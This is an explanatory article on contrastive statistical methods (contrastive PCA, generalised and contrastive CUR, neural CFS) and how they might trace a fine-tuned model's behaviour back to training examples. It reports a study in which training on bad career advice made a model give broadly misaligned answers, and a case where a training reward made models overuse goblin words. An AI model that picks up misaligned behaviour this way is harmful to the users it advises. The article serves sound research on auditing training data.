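# Contrastive feature selection as a way to find the training examples that set a fine-tuned model apart from its base model

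## Foreground and background data, and what is asked of a fine-tuned model

Contrastive feature selection is a family of statistical methods that compare two datasets and find the features that stand out in only one of them. Researchers developed the methods mainly for biomedical studies, where one group has a disease or received a treatment, the other is a control group, and the features are usually genes or proteins. One recent version also selects individual samples, such as cells or patients. A language model before and after fine-tuning forms a similar pair, so the same comparison might help find the training examples that changed the model's behaviour. No published study appears to have tried the sample-selecting version on a language model's training data, so the evidence has to come from the statistics and from related methods that researchers have tested on models.

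In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a clear case of the problem. They trained OLMo 3 7B, an openly available language model, further on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. They then asked it 44 questions about everyday relationships, its view of the world, and safety, and had another model grade the answers. About 45% of the answers were harmful enough to count as misaligned, which was very rare before the extra training. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow bad training leads to broad bad behaviour. A developer who wants to know which of the 5,900 examples caused most of this behaviour can't find them by searching for bad advice, because every example is bad advice.

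### Digits on grass

*Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (Abid, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration of a contrastive method. Its 5,000 images, each 28 by 28 pixels, are handwritten 0s and 1s superimposed on photographs of grass. The usual way to see how such images differ is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Here those directions reflect the grass, because its texture varies far more from image to image than the digits do. A plot of the first two components therefore leaves the 0s and 1s mixed together.

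Abid and colleagues then brought in a second set of images that showed only grass, using different photographs. They looked for a direction $v$ along which the first set varies a great deal and the second set varies little, by maximising

$$v^{\top} C_X v - \alpha\, v^{\top} C_Y v,$$

where $C_X$ and $C_Y$ are the covariance matrices of the two sets and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for variation in the second. With $\alpha = 2$ the images fell into two clusters, one for each digit, although nobody had labelled them.

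The images with digits are the foreground here (many papers call it the target), and the grass images are the background. *Feature Selection in the Contrastive Analysis Setting* (Weinberger, Covert and Lee, 2023) formally states the assumption behind the method. Foreground data vary for reasons that interest the analyst and for reasons that do not, while background data vary only for the uninteresting reasons. The background does not have to match the foreground closely, and Abid and colleagues got similar results with pictures of bikes or sky in place of grass. But if the background contained digits, the subtraction would remove what the analyst was looking for. Abid and colleagues recommend several kinds of pairs, and the closest to a model before and after training is a set of measurements taken before a treatment and a set taken after it.

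Contrastive feature selection differs from testing whether two groups have different averages. A t-test on each pixel shows where the digit images are brighter or darker than plain grass, but it doesn't show which pixels distinguish 0s from 1s.

The name is also easy to confuse with contrastive learning, the technique behind image-and-text models such as CLIP. Contrastive learning trains a network on pairs of items so that matching items get similar representations and mismatched items get different ones. Weinberger and colleagues state outright that the two are unrelated. Hawke, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hope for a formal link one day, but they report in *Contrastive Dimension Reduction*, a review of the field, that newcomers often conflate the two.

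### Leverage scores and CUR

All of these methods start from a data matrix $X$ with one row per sample and one column per feature. The digit images give 5,000 rows and 784 columns, one for each pixel. The singular value decomposition, $X = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, writes any such matrix as a sum of layers. Each layer has a pattern across the features (a right singular vector, one column of $V$), a matching pattern across the samples (a left singular vector, one column of $U$), and a size (a singular value, one diagonal entry of $\Sigma$). The layers are ordered from largest to smallest, and the sum of the first $k$ is the best approximation to $X$ that uses $k$ layers. If the analyst first subtracts each column's average, the right singular vectors are the principal components of PCA.

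A leverage score measures how much one feature contributes to the leading layers. In the notation of Zhang, Love and Li (2025), in *Contrastive CUR*, who extended the idea to foreground and background pairs, the score of feature $d$ is

$$l_d = \sum_{\xi=1}^{k} \left(v_d^{\xi}\right)^2,$$

the sum, over the top $k$ right singular vectors, of the squared $d$-th entry. Take three features and a first right singular vector of (0.8, 0.6, 0). With $k = 1$ the scores are 0.64, 0.36 and 0. If the second vector is (0, 0, 1), then going to $k = 2$ lifts the third feature from 0 to 1, the highest score of the three. That happens even if the second layer is tiny, because the formula leaves out the singular values. Embree (2017), in *CUR Matrix Factorizations*, warns of this effect, and the choice of $k$ therefore matters a good deal. Rows have leverage scores too, which come from the left singular vectors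 in the same way.

Leverage scores are the usual way to build a CUR decomposition, which approximates a matrix by pieces of itself:

$$X \approx C\,U\,R.$$

$C$ holds a few columns copied from $X$, and $R$ holds a few rows copied from $X$. $U$ is a small matrix that joins them, unrelated to the $U$ of the singular value decomposition. *rCUR* (Bodor, Csabai and colleagues, 2012), a paper on software for the method, describes the usual procedure. The analyst draws columns and rows at random, favouring those with high leverage, and then sets $U = C^{+} X R^{+}$, where the plus sign marks a generalised inverse. This choice brings the product $CUR$ as close to $X$ as the chosen columns and rows allow. Some users instead keep the columns and rows with the highest leverage, which makes the result reproducible.

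The singular value decomposition is optimal, so CUR can never beat it with the same number of layers, but CUR can come close. *Relative-Error CUR Matrix Decompositions* (Drineas, Mahoney and Muthukrishnan, 2008) proved that, with high probability, CUR's error is at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times that of the best approximation with $k$ layers, provided the analyst keeps somewhat more than $k$ rows and columns.

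Michael Mahoney and Petros Drineas, who made the case for CUR in data analysis in 2009, accepted this loss because they wanted components that a specialist in the subject could interpret. A singular vector mixes all the variables in a dataset. In a dataset about people, it might be half of age, minus 0.71 of height, plus half of income, an example that Drineas and colleagues use to show how little such a mixture conveys. They add that biologists usually understand a single gene but have no comparable understanding of a weighted sum of 6,000 genes. Mixtures can also misrepresent the data. Embree reproduces an illustration from Mahoney and Drineas with two clouds of points stretched along different axes. The singular vectors miss both axes because they must be at right angles to each other, while two actual rows of the data capture them.

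A small selection of features can retain much of what the full set shows. Bodor and colleagues started with data on 5,520 genes in 31 soft-tissue tumours of three types and kept the 27 genes with the highest leverage. A plot from those 27 separated the tumour types about as well as a plot from all 5,520, though the plots were compared by eye.

For training data, real rows are also more practical than weighted combinations of rows, because a developer can read an example, delete it and retrain the model. A combination such as 0.3 of one conversation minus 0.2 of another doesn't correspond to any example the developer could delete.

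### Two models and their training data

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers that training adjusts. The base model is the model before the training stage under study, and the fine-tuned model is the same model after that stage. A base model may itself have been fine-tuned earlier. For example, the one Paulo and colleagues started from had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

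When a model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Running the same texts through the base and fine-tuned models gives one matrix per model, with a row for each text and a column for each entry of the vector. These two matrices can serve as the foreground and background.

The individual entries of an activation can be hard to interpret, so many researchers use a sparse dictionary, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent, and it often responds to something a person can name, such as legal language or a sarcastic tone. A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary for one model's activations, while a crosscoder covers two models at once, which makes it easier to see latents that belong mainly to one of them.

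Activations and latents describe what changed inside the model. To find where the change came from, training data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) gives the ideal definition of this contribution as the effect of removing the example from the training set. Measuring that exactly would require a separate training run for each example, or 5,900 runs in the career-advice case. Most methods instead use gradients to estimate how training on an example would change the weights, and whether that change would make the behaviour more or less likely.

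### Enriched examples and influential examples

A training example is enriched if it strongly shows a pattern that is prominent in the foreground and weak in the background. It has influence if the model would have behaved differently without it or with less weight on it during training. Contrastive methods measure enrichment. The CUR literature sometimes uses "influence score" for a leverage score, but this refers to influence on the approximation of a matrix. A simple formula connects that influence to the effect of deleting a data point only in special settings such as linear regression.

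Enrichment doesn't always indicate influence. If fifty documents teach the same fact, each may be a clear example of it, yet removing any one of them may change nothing. An example can also resemble the behaviour without having taught it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested for this by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each fact. They then added decoy documents that copied the format of the test questions but concerned a different function. TRAK, a well-known gradient method, then fell to almost no correct retrievals. A method that compared the model's final-layer activations did poorly with or without decoys. This suggests that similar activations may be a poor way to trace behaviour to training examples, although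 the test covered only one layer and one kind of task.

Training examples can be enriched for a habit without being its root cause. In 2025 OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 27 times its share of responses. Staff also found many goblin examples in the fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5. Those examples were clearly enriched, and they may well have reinforced the habit. But the root cause was a reward used in training that scored answers with creature words more highly. According to the company, such answers could then end up in later training data. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, so the effect of filtering alone is unknown.

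A developer can test a claim about influence by removing the flagged examples, retraining the model from the same starting point, and measuring the behaviour. The developer then compares the result with a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random, since a smaller dataset might change the behaviour by itself. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a test of this type. It planted false facts in the training data, such as Canada in place of Italy, removed the ten top-ranked examples for each subject, retrained, and counted how often the model still repeated the falsehood. Attribution methods reduced the count more than simpler baselines did. Retraining tests are needed because influence estimates can be wrong. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to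 the effects of actually changing the data.

Paulo and colleagues ran the test on their career-advice model, with twelve training runs for each condition. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate of 45%. Removing the 20% with the highest estimated influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. They also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. Removing the 20% it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

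In a further experiment, Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice half and half, which is closer to what a developer would face. Given one bad example and one good one, WildGuard now ranked the bad one as more harmful 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for the influence score. They report that filtering by the influence score still worked better than filtering by WildGuard.

But the gains were modest. A model trained without the most influential fifth of the career advice would still give misaligned answers about 40% of the time. The low-scoring examples weren't safe to keep either. A model trained only on a selection of them, amounting to 5% of the data, still gave misaligned answers around 20% of the time.

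## Contrastive versions of CUR in case-control data

Contrastive PCA returns directions that mix every feature rather than a short list of genes or pixels. Generalised CUR (2021) and contrastive CUR (2025) combine the contrastive idea with CUR and return actual columns and rows. They use the background differently, and a weakness of contrastive PCA helps explain why this difference matters.

### Subtracting the background or dividing by it

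The direction $v$ that contrastive PCA returns is the eigenvector of $C_X-\alpha C_Y$ with the largest eigenvalue, and the next few eigenvectors give further directions. Some authors write $\gamma$ for $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary PCA on the foreground, while an infinite $\alpha$ rules out every direction along which the background varies. The analyst has to choose a value between these extremes. The software of Abid and colleagues tries 40 values from 0.1 to 1,000, groups the values that lead to similar results, and plots one result from each group.

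*Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* (De Oliveira, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traces the need for $\alpha$ to sampling error. Plain subtraction would be enough with unlimited data, but in a finite sample every variance estimate is slightly off, and the errors are largest in the directions that vary most. An error in one of those directions can easily exceed a real difference in a direction that varies less. In one simulation, the real difference lay in the 71st and 72nd directions, ranked by variance. Contrastive PCA found it with $\alpha=2$, while other values gave wrong answers that looked just as plausible. In a harder simulation, $\alpha=2.6$ worked, but 2.2 and 3.0 did not.

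They showed the same problem with photographs of faces. The foreground contained happy and angry faces, and the background contained neutral faces of the same people. The automatic procedure returned $\alpha=0.2$ and $\alpha=1.7$. With 0.2, the faces fell into two neat clusters, but these reflected skin colour, which should have cancelled out because the same people were in both sets. With 1.7, the happy faces separated from the angry ones, though less neatly. An analyst without labels could easily have preferred 0.2 for its neater clusters.

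Dividing by the background variance avoids the parameter. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$\frac{v^{\top}C_Xv}{v^{\top}C_Yv}.$$

Suppose one feature has a variance of 100 in the foreground and 90 in the background, and another has variances of 4 and 1. Subtracting the background variance with $\alpha=1$ ranks the first feature higher (10 against 3), while dividing by it ranks the second higher (4 against about 1.1). The directions with the highest ratios solve the generalised eigenvalue problem $C_Xv=\lambda C_Yv$, where $\lambda$ is the ratio.

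De Oliveira and colleagues offer this ratio as one variant of their method. Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi (2025), in *Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition*, pointed out that the underlying problem is old and also appears in linear discriminant analysis. They add that these methods aren't truly unsupervised, because the researcher's division of the data into two groups acts as labels. Carilli, Jackson and Pachter (2025), in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis I*, derived contrastive PCA as an approximation to the ratio that holds only under a strong assumption. They also simulated a case in which the ratio found the right direction and contrastive PCA failed across a wide range of $\alpha$. Jackson, Carilli and Pachter (2026), in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II*, extended the ratio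 to spatial data and measurements over time, and report that subtraction can again give arbitrary results there, depending on the parameter.

Dividing by the background variance gives a very large ratio in any direction where the background hardly varies, even if the foreground varies little there too. Such directions always exist when there are fewer background samples than features. The software of de Oliveira and colleagues excludes directions with zero variance before dividing, while Carilli and colleagues add a small constant to the background variance in every direction. Contrastive CUR also divides by a background quantity and handles small values in a similar way.

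### Generalised CUR

Gidisu and Hochstenbach (2021), in *A Generalized CUR decomposition for matrix pairs*, started from the ratio. Let $X$ be the foreground matrix and $Y$ the background matrix, with the same features as columns. The generalised singular value decomposition splits both at once:

$$X=U\,\Gamma\,Z^{\top},\qquad Y=V\,\Delta\,Z^{\top}.$$

Both equations share the matrix $Z$, whose columns are patterns across the features. The diagonal entries $\gamma_i$ of $\Gamma$ and $\delta_i$ of $\Delta$ give the weight of pattern $i$ in each dataset, scaled so that $\gamma_i^2+\delta_i^2=1$. The patterns are sorted by decreasing $\gamma_i/\delta_i$, so the most distinctively foreground pattern comes first. If the data are centred, $(\gamma_i/\delta_i)^2$ equals the variance ratio from the previous section, up to a constant factor that depends on the sample sizes.

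The method then picks features greedily from the columns of $Z$. It first picks the feature with the largest entry, ignoring sign, in the first pattern. It then subtracts a multiple of the first pattern from the second, chosen to make the picked feature's entry zero, and picks the feature with the largest remaining entry, again ignoring sign. Suppose the first two patterns are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.5). The first pick is feature 1. Feature 1 also has the largest entry in the second pattern, but subtracting 0.875 times the first pattern leaves (0, −0.425, 0.5), so the second pick is feature 3. The subtraction keeps the method from picking the same feature twice and makes it less likely to pick features that carry the same information.

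Gidisu and Hochstenbach keep the same columns for both matrices, so there is one list of features and the two approximations are directly comparable. The method picks rows separately for each matrix with the same greedy procedure, using $U$ for the foreground and $V$ for the background. The background still affects the choice of foreground rows, because each column of $U$ holds the foreground samples' scores along one of the high-ratio directions. The method therefore picks samples that stand out where the foreground varies more than the background.

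They tested the choice of features on an artificial dataset with 30 features and 400 points, split into four groups of 100. The first ten features were noise with a variance of 100. The next ten averaged 0 in two of the groups and 6 in the other two. The last ten averaged 0 in two groups and 3 in the other two, but with the groups paired differently, so both sets of ten were needed to tell all four groups apart. The background data had the same noise in the first ten features, a variance of 9 in the next ten and a variance of 1 in the last ten.

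Ordinary CUR and generalised CUR each selected columns without seeing the group labels. Gidisu and Hochstenbach then trained a classifier to predict the groups from the selected columns alone. With five columns and a classifier based on error-correcting output codes (ECOC), which combine several two-way classifiers, the error was 0.793 for ordinary CUR and 0.055 for generalised CUR. Random guessing among four equal groups would give 0.75, so the five columns from ordinary CUR did no better than chance. With ten columns, the errors were 0.485 and 0.063. A classifier that used the generalised singular vectors, which are mixtures of all 30 features, made no errors, so using real columns instead raised the error only slightly.

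The example also shows why it helps to analyse features together. Each of the middle ten features has a variance of 10 in the foreground and 9 in the background, which is only a small difference. But all ten shift together from group to group, so along the direction that weights them equally, the foreground variance is 91 while the background variance is still 9. A method that compared variances one feature at a time would miss most of this contrast.

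In *Randomized GCUR decompositions*, Cao, Wei and Xie (2023) repeated the test with 10,000 points and 600 features, keeping 30 columns. The ECOC error was about 0.067 for generalised CUR and 0.75 for ordinary CUR. They contributed a faster version of generalised CUR that uses random projections and had nearly the same error.

The real-data test used bone marrow cells from a patient with leukaemia. The foreground was 4,501 of the patient's cells, taken before and after a stem-cell transplant. The background was 4,457 cells from two healthy people, and the features were the 1,000 genes that varied most. Gidisu and Hochstenbach plotted the patient's cells using the first three genes that each method selected. With generalised CUR, a plane could almost separate the cells from before and after the transplant. With ordinary CUR, the two groups overlapped. Gidisu and Hochstenbach judged this result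 from the plots and gave no error rate, so it is weaker evidence than the artificial example. Both experiments evaluated only the selected features, so they don't show whether the selected rows would be the ones an investigator wants.

### Contrastive CUR

Zhang and colleagues replaced the joint decomposition with two separate ones. Their method, contrastive CUR, first takes the ordinary singular value decomposition of the foreground and of the background. From the top $k$ right singular vectors of each, it computes a leverage score for every feature, $l_d^x$ in the foreground and $l_d^y$ in the background. It then gives feature $d$ the contrastive score

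$$\frac{l_d^x}{l_d^y+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant, and keeps the $c$ features with the highest scores. To choose samples, it discards all the other columns of the foreground matrix and runs ordinary CUR on what remains. It computes a leverage score for each row of this narrower matrix and keeps the $r$ highest.

Gidisu and Hochstenbach's generalised CUR selects features and samples together, which Zhang and colleagues overlook when they say that earlier contrastive methods can't. Their experiments don't compare it with contrastive CUR either. Contrastive CUR is simpler and, unlike generalised CUR, doesn't require the background to contain at least as many samples as features. But Cao and colleagues note that keeping the columns with the highest leverage, as contrastive CUR does within each step, doesn't rigorously guarantee the quality of the approximation.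 Zhang and colleagues accept this because they want to find distinctive features and samples rather than rebuild the matrix accurately.

Separate decompositions also change what counts as a contrast. Leverage scores leave out the singular values, so they don't show how large the leading patterns are. Suppose three features vary independently, with variances of 4, 2 and 1 in the background and 4, 20 and 1 in the foreground. With $k=2$, the leverage scores are 1, 1 and 0 in both datasets, so the second feature, whose variance has grown tenfold, gets the same contrastive score as the first, which hasn't changed. The variance ratio would pick out the second feature.

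A leverage score can't exceed 1, so a feature with a background leverage of 0.5 can't have a contrastive score above 2. Contrastive CUR therefore strongly favours features that were unimportant in the background over features that were already important and became more so. In a comparison of two models, it could miss a trait that the base model already had and fine-tuning amplified.

### How contrastive CUR chooses samples

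The background helps select the columns, but the row step doesn't use it directly. Adding an exact copy of a selected foreground sample to the control group would therefore leave that sample's leverage score unchanged, as long as the selected columns stayed the same. In generalised CUR, by contrast, the background helps set the directions along which the foreground samples are scored.

A high row score therefore means that a sample is prominent among the foreground samples in the selected features. How the score measures prominence depends on $k$. If $k$ equals the number of selected columns, the leverage score of row $i$ is

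$$x_i^{\top}\left(X_C^{\top}X_C\right)^{-1}x_i,$$

where $X_C$ is the foreground restricted to the selected columns and $x_i$ is that row written as a column vector. This is a standard measure of how extreme a data point is, and statisticians use it to find outliers. It rescales all directions to the same size, so an unusual value in a minor direction counts as much as one in a major direction. In the simulation of Zhang and colleagues $k$ and $c$ were both 10, and with real data they used $k=7$ and $c=10$, which is close to this case.

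Ranking training examples by leverage can put extreme examples of a new pattern above typical ones. If 500 training conversations all teach the same tone in much the same way, they share the leverage for that pattern and each gets a low score. A single odd conversation can score higher than any of them, so the top of the list could consist mostly of oddities, with the 500 conversations further down.

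### The simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested contrastive CUR on simulated data in which they knew the right answer. They generated 500 foreground samples and 500 background samples with 100 features each, according to

$$x_i=Vz_i+Wt_i+\text{noise},\qquad y_j=Vs_j+\text{noise}.$$

The matrix $V$ determines which features carry the variation that both groups share, and $W$ determines which carry the variation found only in the foreground. Each kind of variation had five underlying dimensions. The researchers set all entries of these matrices with absolute value below 1.8 to zero, which left roughly 31 of the 100 features with some foreground-only variation. They did the same to the values for individual samples, so only some samples carried the foreground signal. They repeated the simulation 100 times.

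At a given depth in its ranked list, contrastive CUR had found more features with foreground-only variation, and fewer with shared variation, than ordinary CUR or a neural method described in the next section. The row step was also better than ordinary CUR at finding samples that carried the foreground signal. This is the only test of the row step against known answers.

Contrastive PCA was competitive at choosing features, even though the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 1 and chose features by the size of their weights in the first direction only, although the foreground had five dimensions of its own. They acknowledge that using one direction may not be ideal. A tuned version that used several directions might have matched or beaten contrastive CUR. The simulated background was ideal because it contained only the shared variation and noise, which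 is rarely true of real control groups or base models.

### Mice, cancer cells and gut infections

Zhang and colleagues used $k=7$, $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and $c=10$ for all three biological datasets. They report that the results changed little for $k$ between 5 and 10. They kept 25 rows from the smallest dataset and 200 from each of the others.

| Data | Foreground | Background | Features | Some features that contrastive CUR selected |
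|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse protein | 270 samples from mice given shock therapy, with and without Down syndrome | 135 samples from untreated mice without Down syndrome | 77 | *Sod1*, *Tau*, *Il1b* |
| Idasanutlin | 3,096 cancer cells given the drug | 2,831 cells from the same lines given only a solvent | 1,000 | *Fdxr*, *Kank3*, *Ccdc60* |
| Gut infection | 4,481 gut cells from mice infected with *Salmonella* or a parasitic worm | 3,240 gut cells from healthy mice | 1,000 | *Retnlb*, *Saa1*, *Lrg1* |

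The mouse data have become a standard test for contrastive methods. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, used them to show that contrastive PCA can separate the mice with Down syndrome from the others when ordinary PCA can't. Contrastive CUR selected proteins whose levels differed between treated and untreated mice and between the two kinds of treated mice. These included *Sod1*, which other research links to Down syndrome, and *Tau* and *Il1b*, which other research links to stress. The 25 samples that contrastive CUR selected included more from mice with Down syndrome than the 25 that ordinary CUR selected.

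Zhang and colleagues count this as a success because the selected samples represent the foreground better. Hawke and colleagues, whose review shares two authors with the contrastive CUR paper, likewise praise the "balanced mix" of mice. But a balanced sample of the foreground is different from the samples that set it apart from the background. Since none of the control mice had Down syndrome, a method that selected only for differences might reasonably pick mice with Down syndrome almost every time.

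The drug data come closest to having a known answer. Idasanutlin activates p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, but only in cells with a working copy of the gene *TP53*. Seven of the 24 cell lines had one. Contrastive CUR selected *Fdxr*, a direct target of p53 that became more active in all seven lines. It also selected *Kank3* and *Ccdc60*, which were almost inactive in the untreated cells. Contrastive PCA also found *Fdxr* but missed *Ccdc60*. Several of the genes that only ordinary CUR selected were related to general cell growth, not specifically to the drug.

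The 200 cells that contrastive CUR selected included at least one from each of the seven responsive lines, while ordinary CUR missed some of them. This is encouraging, but reaching all seven is easy. If the 24 lines were of similar size, 200 cells drawn at random would include about eight from each. The share of the 200 cells that came from responsive lines would be a better measure, because it would also reflect how many came from unresponsive lines.

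In the infection data, nearly all the genes that only contrastive CUR selected had near-zero expression in healthy cells. One of them, *Retnlb*, helps the gut expel parasites. Among samples, contrastive CUR favoured enterocytes (the absorbing cells of the gut lining), their precursors, and the goblet cells that produce mucus. Zhang and colleagues saw the largest changes in these cell types. Ordinary CUR heavily favoured tuft cells, another cell type in the gut lining, and selected no enterocyte precursors.

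### Judging the results by their biology

In all three datasets, Zhang and colleagues judged the selected features mainly by looking up what each gene or protein does. This is a reasonable check for a method meant to suggest leads, but it doesn't distinguish the methods very well, because genes have many functions and each dataset had been reduced to features likely to matter. The rival methods also made choices that are easy to defend. Ordinary CUR and contrastive PCA both selected *Reg3g*, which protects against infections such as *Salmonella*. The neural method selected *Tgm2* in the drug data, which plays a part in how p53 suppresses tumours, and *Dyrk1a* in the mouse data, which other researchers have linked to Down syndrome.

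A test whose scoring was fixed in advance would be more convincing. Gidisu and Hochstenbach's artificial example had such a test, which was whether a classifier could predict the group. For the drug data, a researcher could list the known targets of p53 beforehand and count how many each method finds.

The same concern applies to training data. Someone who reads the top 25 examples from a list can usually think of a way each might have caused the behaviour. The retraining test doesn't depend on such explanations.

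### Differential expression tests

A biologist comparing treated and untreated cells would usually start with a differential expression analysis, which tests each gene separately, for example with a t-test or a Wilcoxon test, to see whether its activity differs between the groups. Zhang and colleagues want another method, partly because testing genes separately ignores the correlations between them. They also want to find structure that exists only in the foreground, whereas these tests, like the t-test on the digit images, find differences between the groups.

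Carilli and colleagues compared about 48,000 cell nuclei from the kidneys of female mice with about 42,000 from males and looked for genes that varied mainly among the females. One of the top genes was *Acsm2*. In one type of kidney cell, its activity varied more from cell to cell in females than in males, but its average was lower in females. A search for genes with higher average activity in females would have missed it.

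It is less clear that contrastive CUR found genes of this kind. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare it with a differential expression test. *Fdxr* became consistently more active in every responsive cell line, which is what such a test detects. The genes that were nearly silent in the controls and active in the foreground would often also differ in average expression, although Zhang and colleagues argue that standard analyses tend to filter out genes this rare.

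The published algorithm also doesn't subtract each feature's average before the decomposition, whereas Hawke and colleagues assume centred data throughout their review. Without centring, the first singular vector often points towards the average of the data, so contrastive CUR would partly compare averages. An analyst using it to find what differential expression misses should centre both datasets first and run the simpler test alongside it to see what contrastive CUR adds.

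Another advantage of differential expression tests is that they give p-values. Abid and colleagues say that contrastive PCA doesn't, and that its patterns need confirmation by hypothesis tests or other evidence. Contrastive CUR also returns a ranking with no measure of uncertainty, and it will return ten features even if the two groups don't differ.

### Features that are almost absent from the background

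The constant $\varepsilon$ can affect which features contrastive CUR selects. In an invented example with four features and $k=1$, the top right singular vector is (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) in the foreground and (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) in the background. The leverage scores are the squares of these entries.

| Feature | Foreground leverage | Background leverage | Score with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ | Score with $\varepsilon=0.05$ |
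|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 250,000 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.2 |

Feature 3 ranks first with either setting, as it should, since it matters in the foreground and is absent from the background. If the analyst keeps two features, the second is feature 4 with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and feature 1 with $\varepsilon=0.05$. Feature 4 accounts for only 1% of the foreground leverage, but with the smaller $\varepsilon$ its score is more than 10,000 times that of feature 1 because its background leverage is zero. The order of these two features changes when $\varepsilon$ passes about 0.013, roughly 13,000 times the value Zhang and colleagues used.

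They added $\varepsilon$ to prevent this, and they report that $10^{-6}$ was a robust safeguard in practice. However, that value seems to protect only against extremely small leverage scores. Leverage scores add up to $k$, so with $k=7$ and 1,000 genes the average score is 0.007. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, a gene with no background leverage and a thousandth of the average leverage in the foreground would get a contrastive score of 7. A gene with a background leverage of 0.2 couldn't score above 5, even if it had the maximum foreground leverage of 1.

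This may partly explain why contrastive CUR so often selected genes that were nearly silent in the controls. Zhang and colleagues see that as a strength, and in some cases they are probably right. *Retnlb*, for example, responds to parasites, and an ordinary analysis might have discarded it. But a gene that a few cells expressed by chance would also score highly, and the score alone can't distinguish the two cases.

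Zhang and colleagues advise checking the distribution of background leverage scores before setting $\varepsilon$, and increasing $\varepsilon$ slightly if some scores are close to zero. They hope to see an automatic way to set it in future. Hawke and colleagues complain that papers on contrastive methods seldom justify such settings, so two analysts with similar data may reach different conclusions. They suggest checking whether a method selects the same features when the background changes slightly. Setting a minimum foreground leverage before computing any ratios would be an even simpler precaution. In the example, a minimum of 0.05 would remove feature 4 and leave the others.

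The problem would probably be worse with language model latents than with genes. A latent in a sparse dictionary is inactive on most texts by design, so many latents might almost never activate in the base model. Suppose contrastive CUR selects one that activates on only one training example in the fine-tuned model. If the row step uses as many singular vectors as there are selected columns, that example gets a leverage score of 1, the highest possible. One accidental activation would then put an irrelevant example at the top of the list.

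## Contrastive feature selection with a neural network

Both contrastive versions of CUR rely on singular vectors. If the variation shared by the two groups follows a curved pattern, a few singular vectors may describe it poorly. Weinberger and colleagues use neural networks, which can fit such patterns. Their method, CFS, first learns to describe the background, then looks for a few features that capture what this description misses in the foreground.

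### The two stages

Stage one trains an autoencoder on the background data alone. An autoencoder has an encoder $g$, which compresses each sample into a short code, and a decoder $h$, which rebuilds the sample from the code. In the digit experiment, the code had 20 numbers for an image of 784 pixels. With $y$ as a background sample, training minimises the average squared error of the rebuilt samples:

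$$\min_{g,\,h}\ \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\lVert h(g(y))-y\rVert^2.$$

Stage two freezes the encoder, drops the decoder and switches to the foreground data. For each foreground sample $x$, a new network $f$ receives the code $b=g(x)$ together with a few of the features of $x$, and learns to rebuild all of $x$ from them. A feature adds little if $f$ can already predict it from the code, so the most useful features carry variation missing from the code.

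There are more than $10^{39}$ ways to choose 20 pixels from 784, so CFS can't try them all. It uses a technique from *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), which multiplies each feature by a gate between 0 and 1:

$$G_i=\max(0,\min(1,\mu_i+\zeta_i)).$$

Here $\zeta_i$ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and training adjusts $\mu_i$. The gate is almost always closed when $\mu_i$ is well below 0 and almost always fully open when $\mu_i$ is well above 1. Gradient training can move $\mu_i$ gradually between these ranges, which it couldn't do with a strict choice between 0 and 1. Earlier gates of this kind used noise with heavier tails, which often made the selected features inconsistent.

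The objective for stage two is

$$\min_{f,\,\mu}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(b,\;x\odot G)-x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its gate and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The term $\Phi(\mu_i/\sigma)$ is the probability that gate $i$ is at least partly open. With $\sigma=0.5$, the value that Weinberger and colleagues used, it is 0.84 for $\mu_i=0.5$ and 0.16 for $\mu_i=-0.5$. The sum is therefore the expected number of open gates, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. The analyst adjusts $\lambda$ until the desired number of features have a positive $\mu_i$.

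### What the theorem guarantees

Weinberger and colleagues justify the two stages with a theorem about mutual information. Let $s$ be the salient variable, meaning the variation of interest, and let $z$ be the background variable. The code is $b$ and the selected features are $a$. The mutual information $I(a;s)$ measures how much knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $s$, and the entropy $H(z)$ is the total uncertainty about $z$. Theorem 1 states that

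$$I(a;s)\ \ge\ I(a;x\mid b)+I(b;x\mid s)-H(z)-4\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a small number that limits how far the assumptions below may fail.

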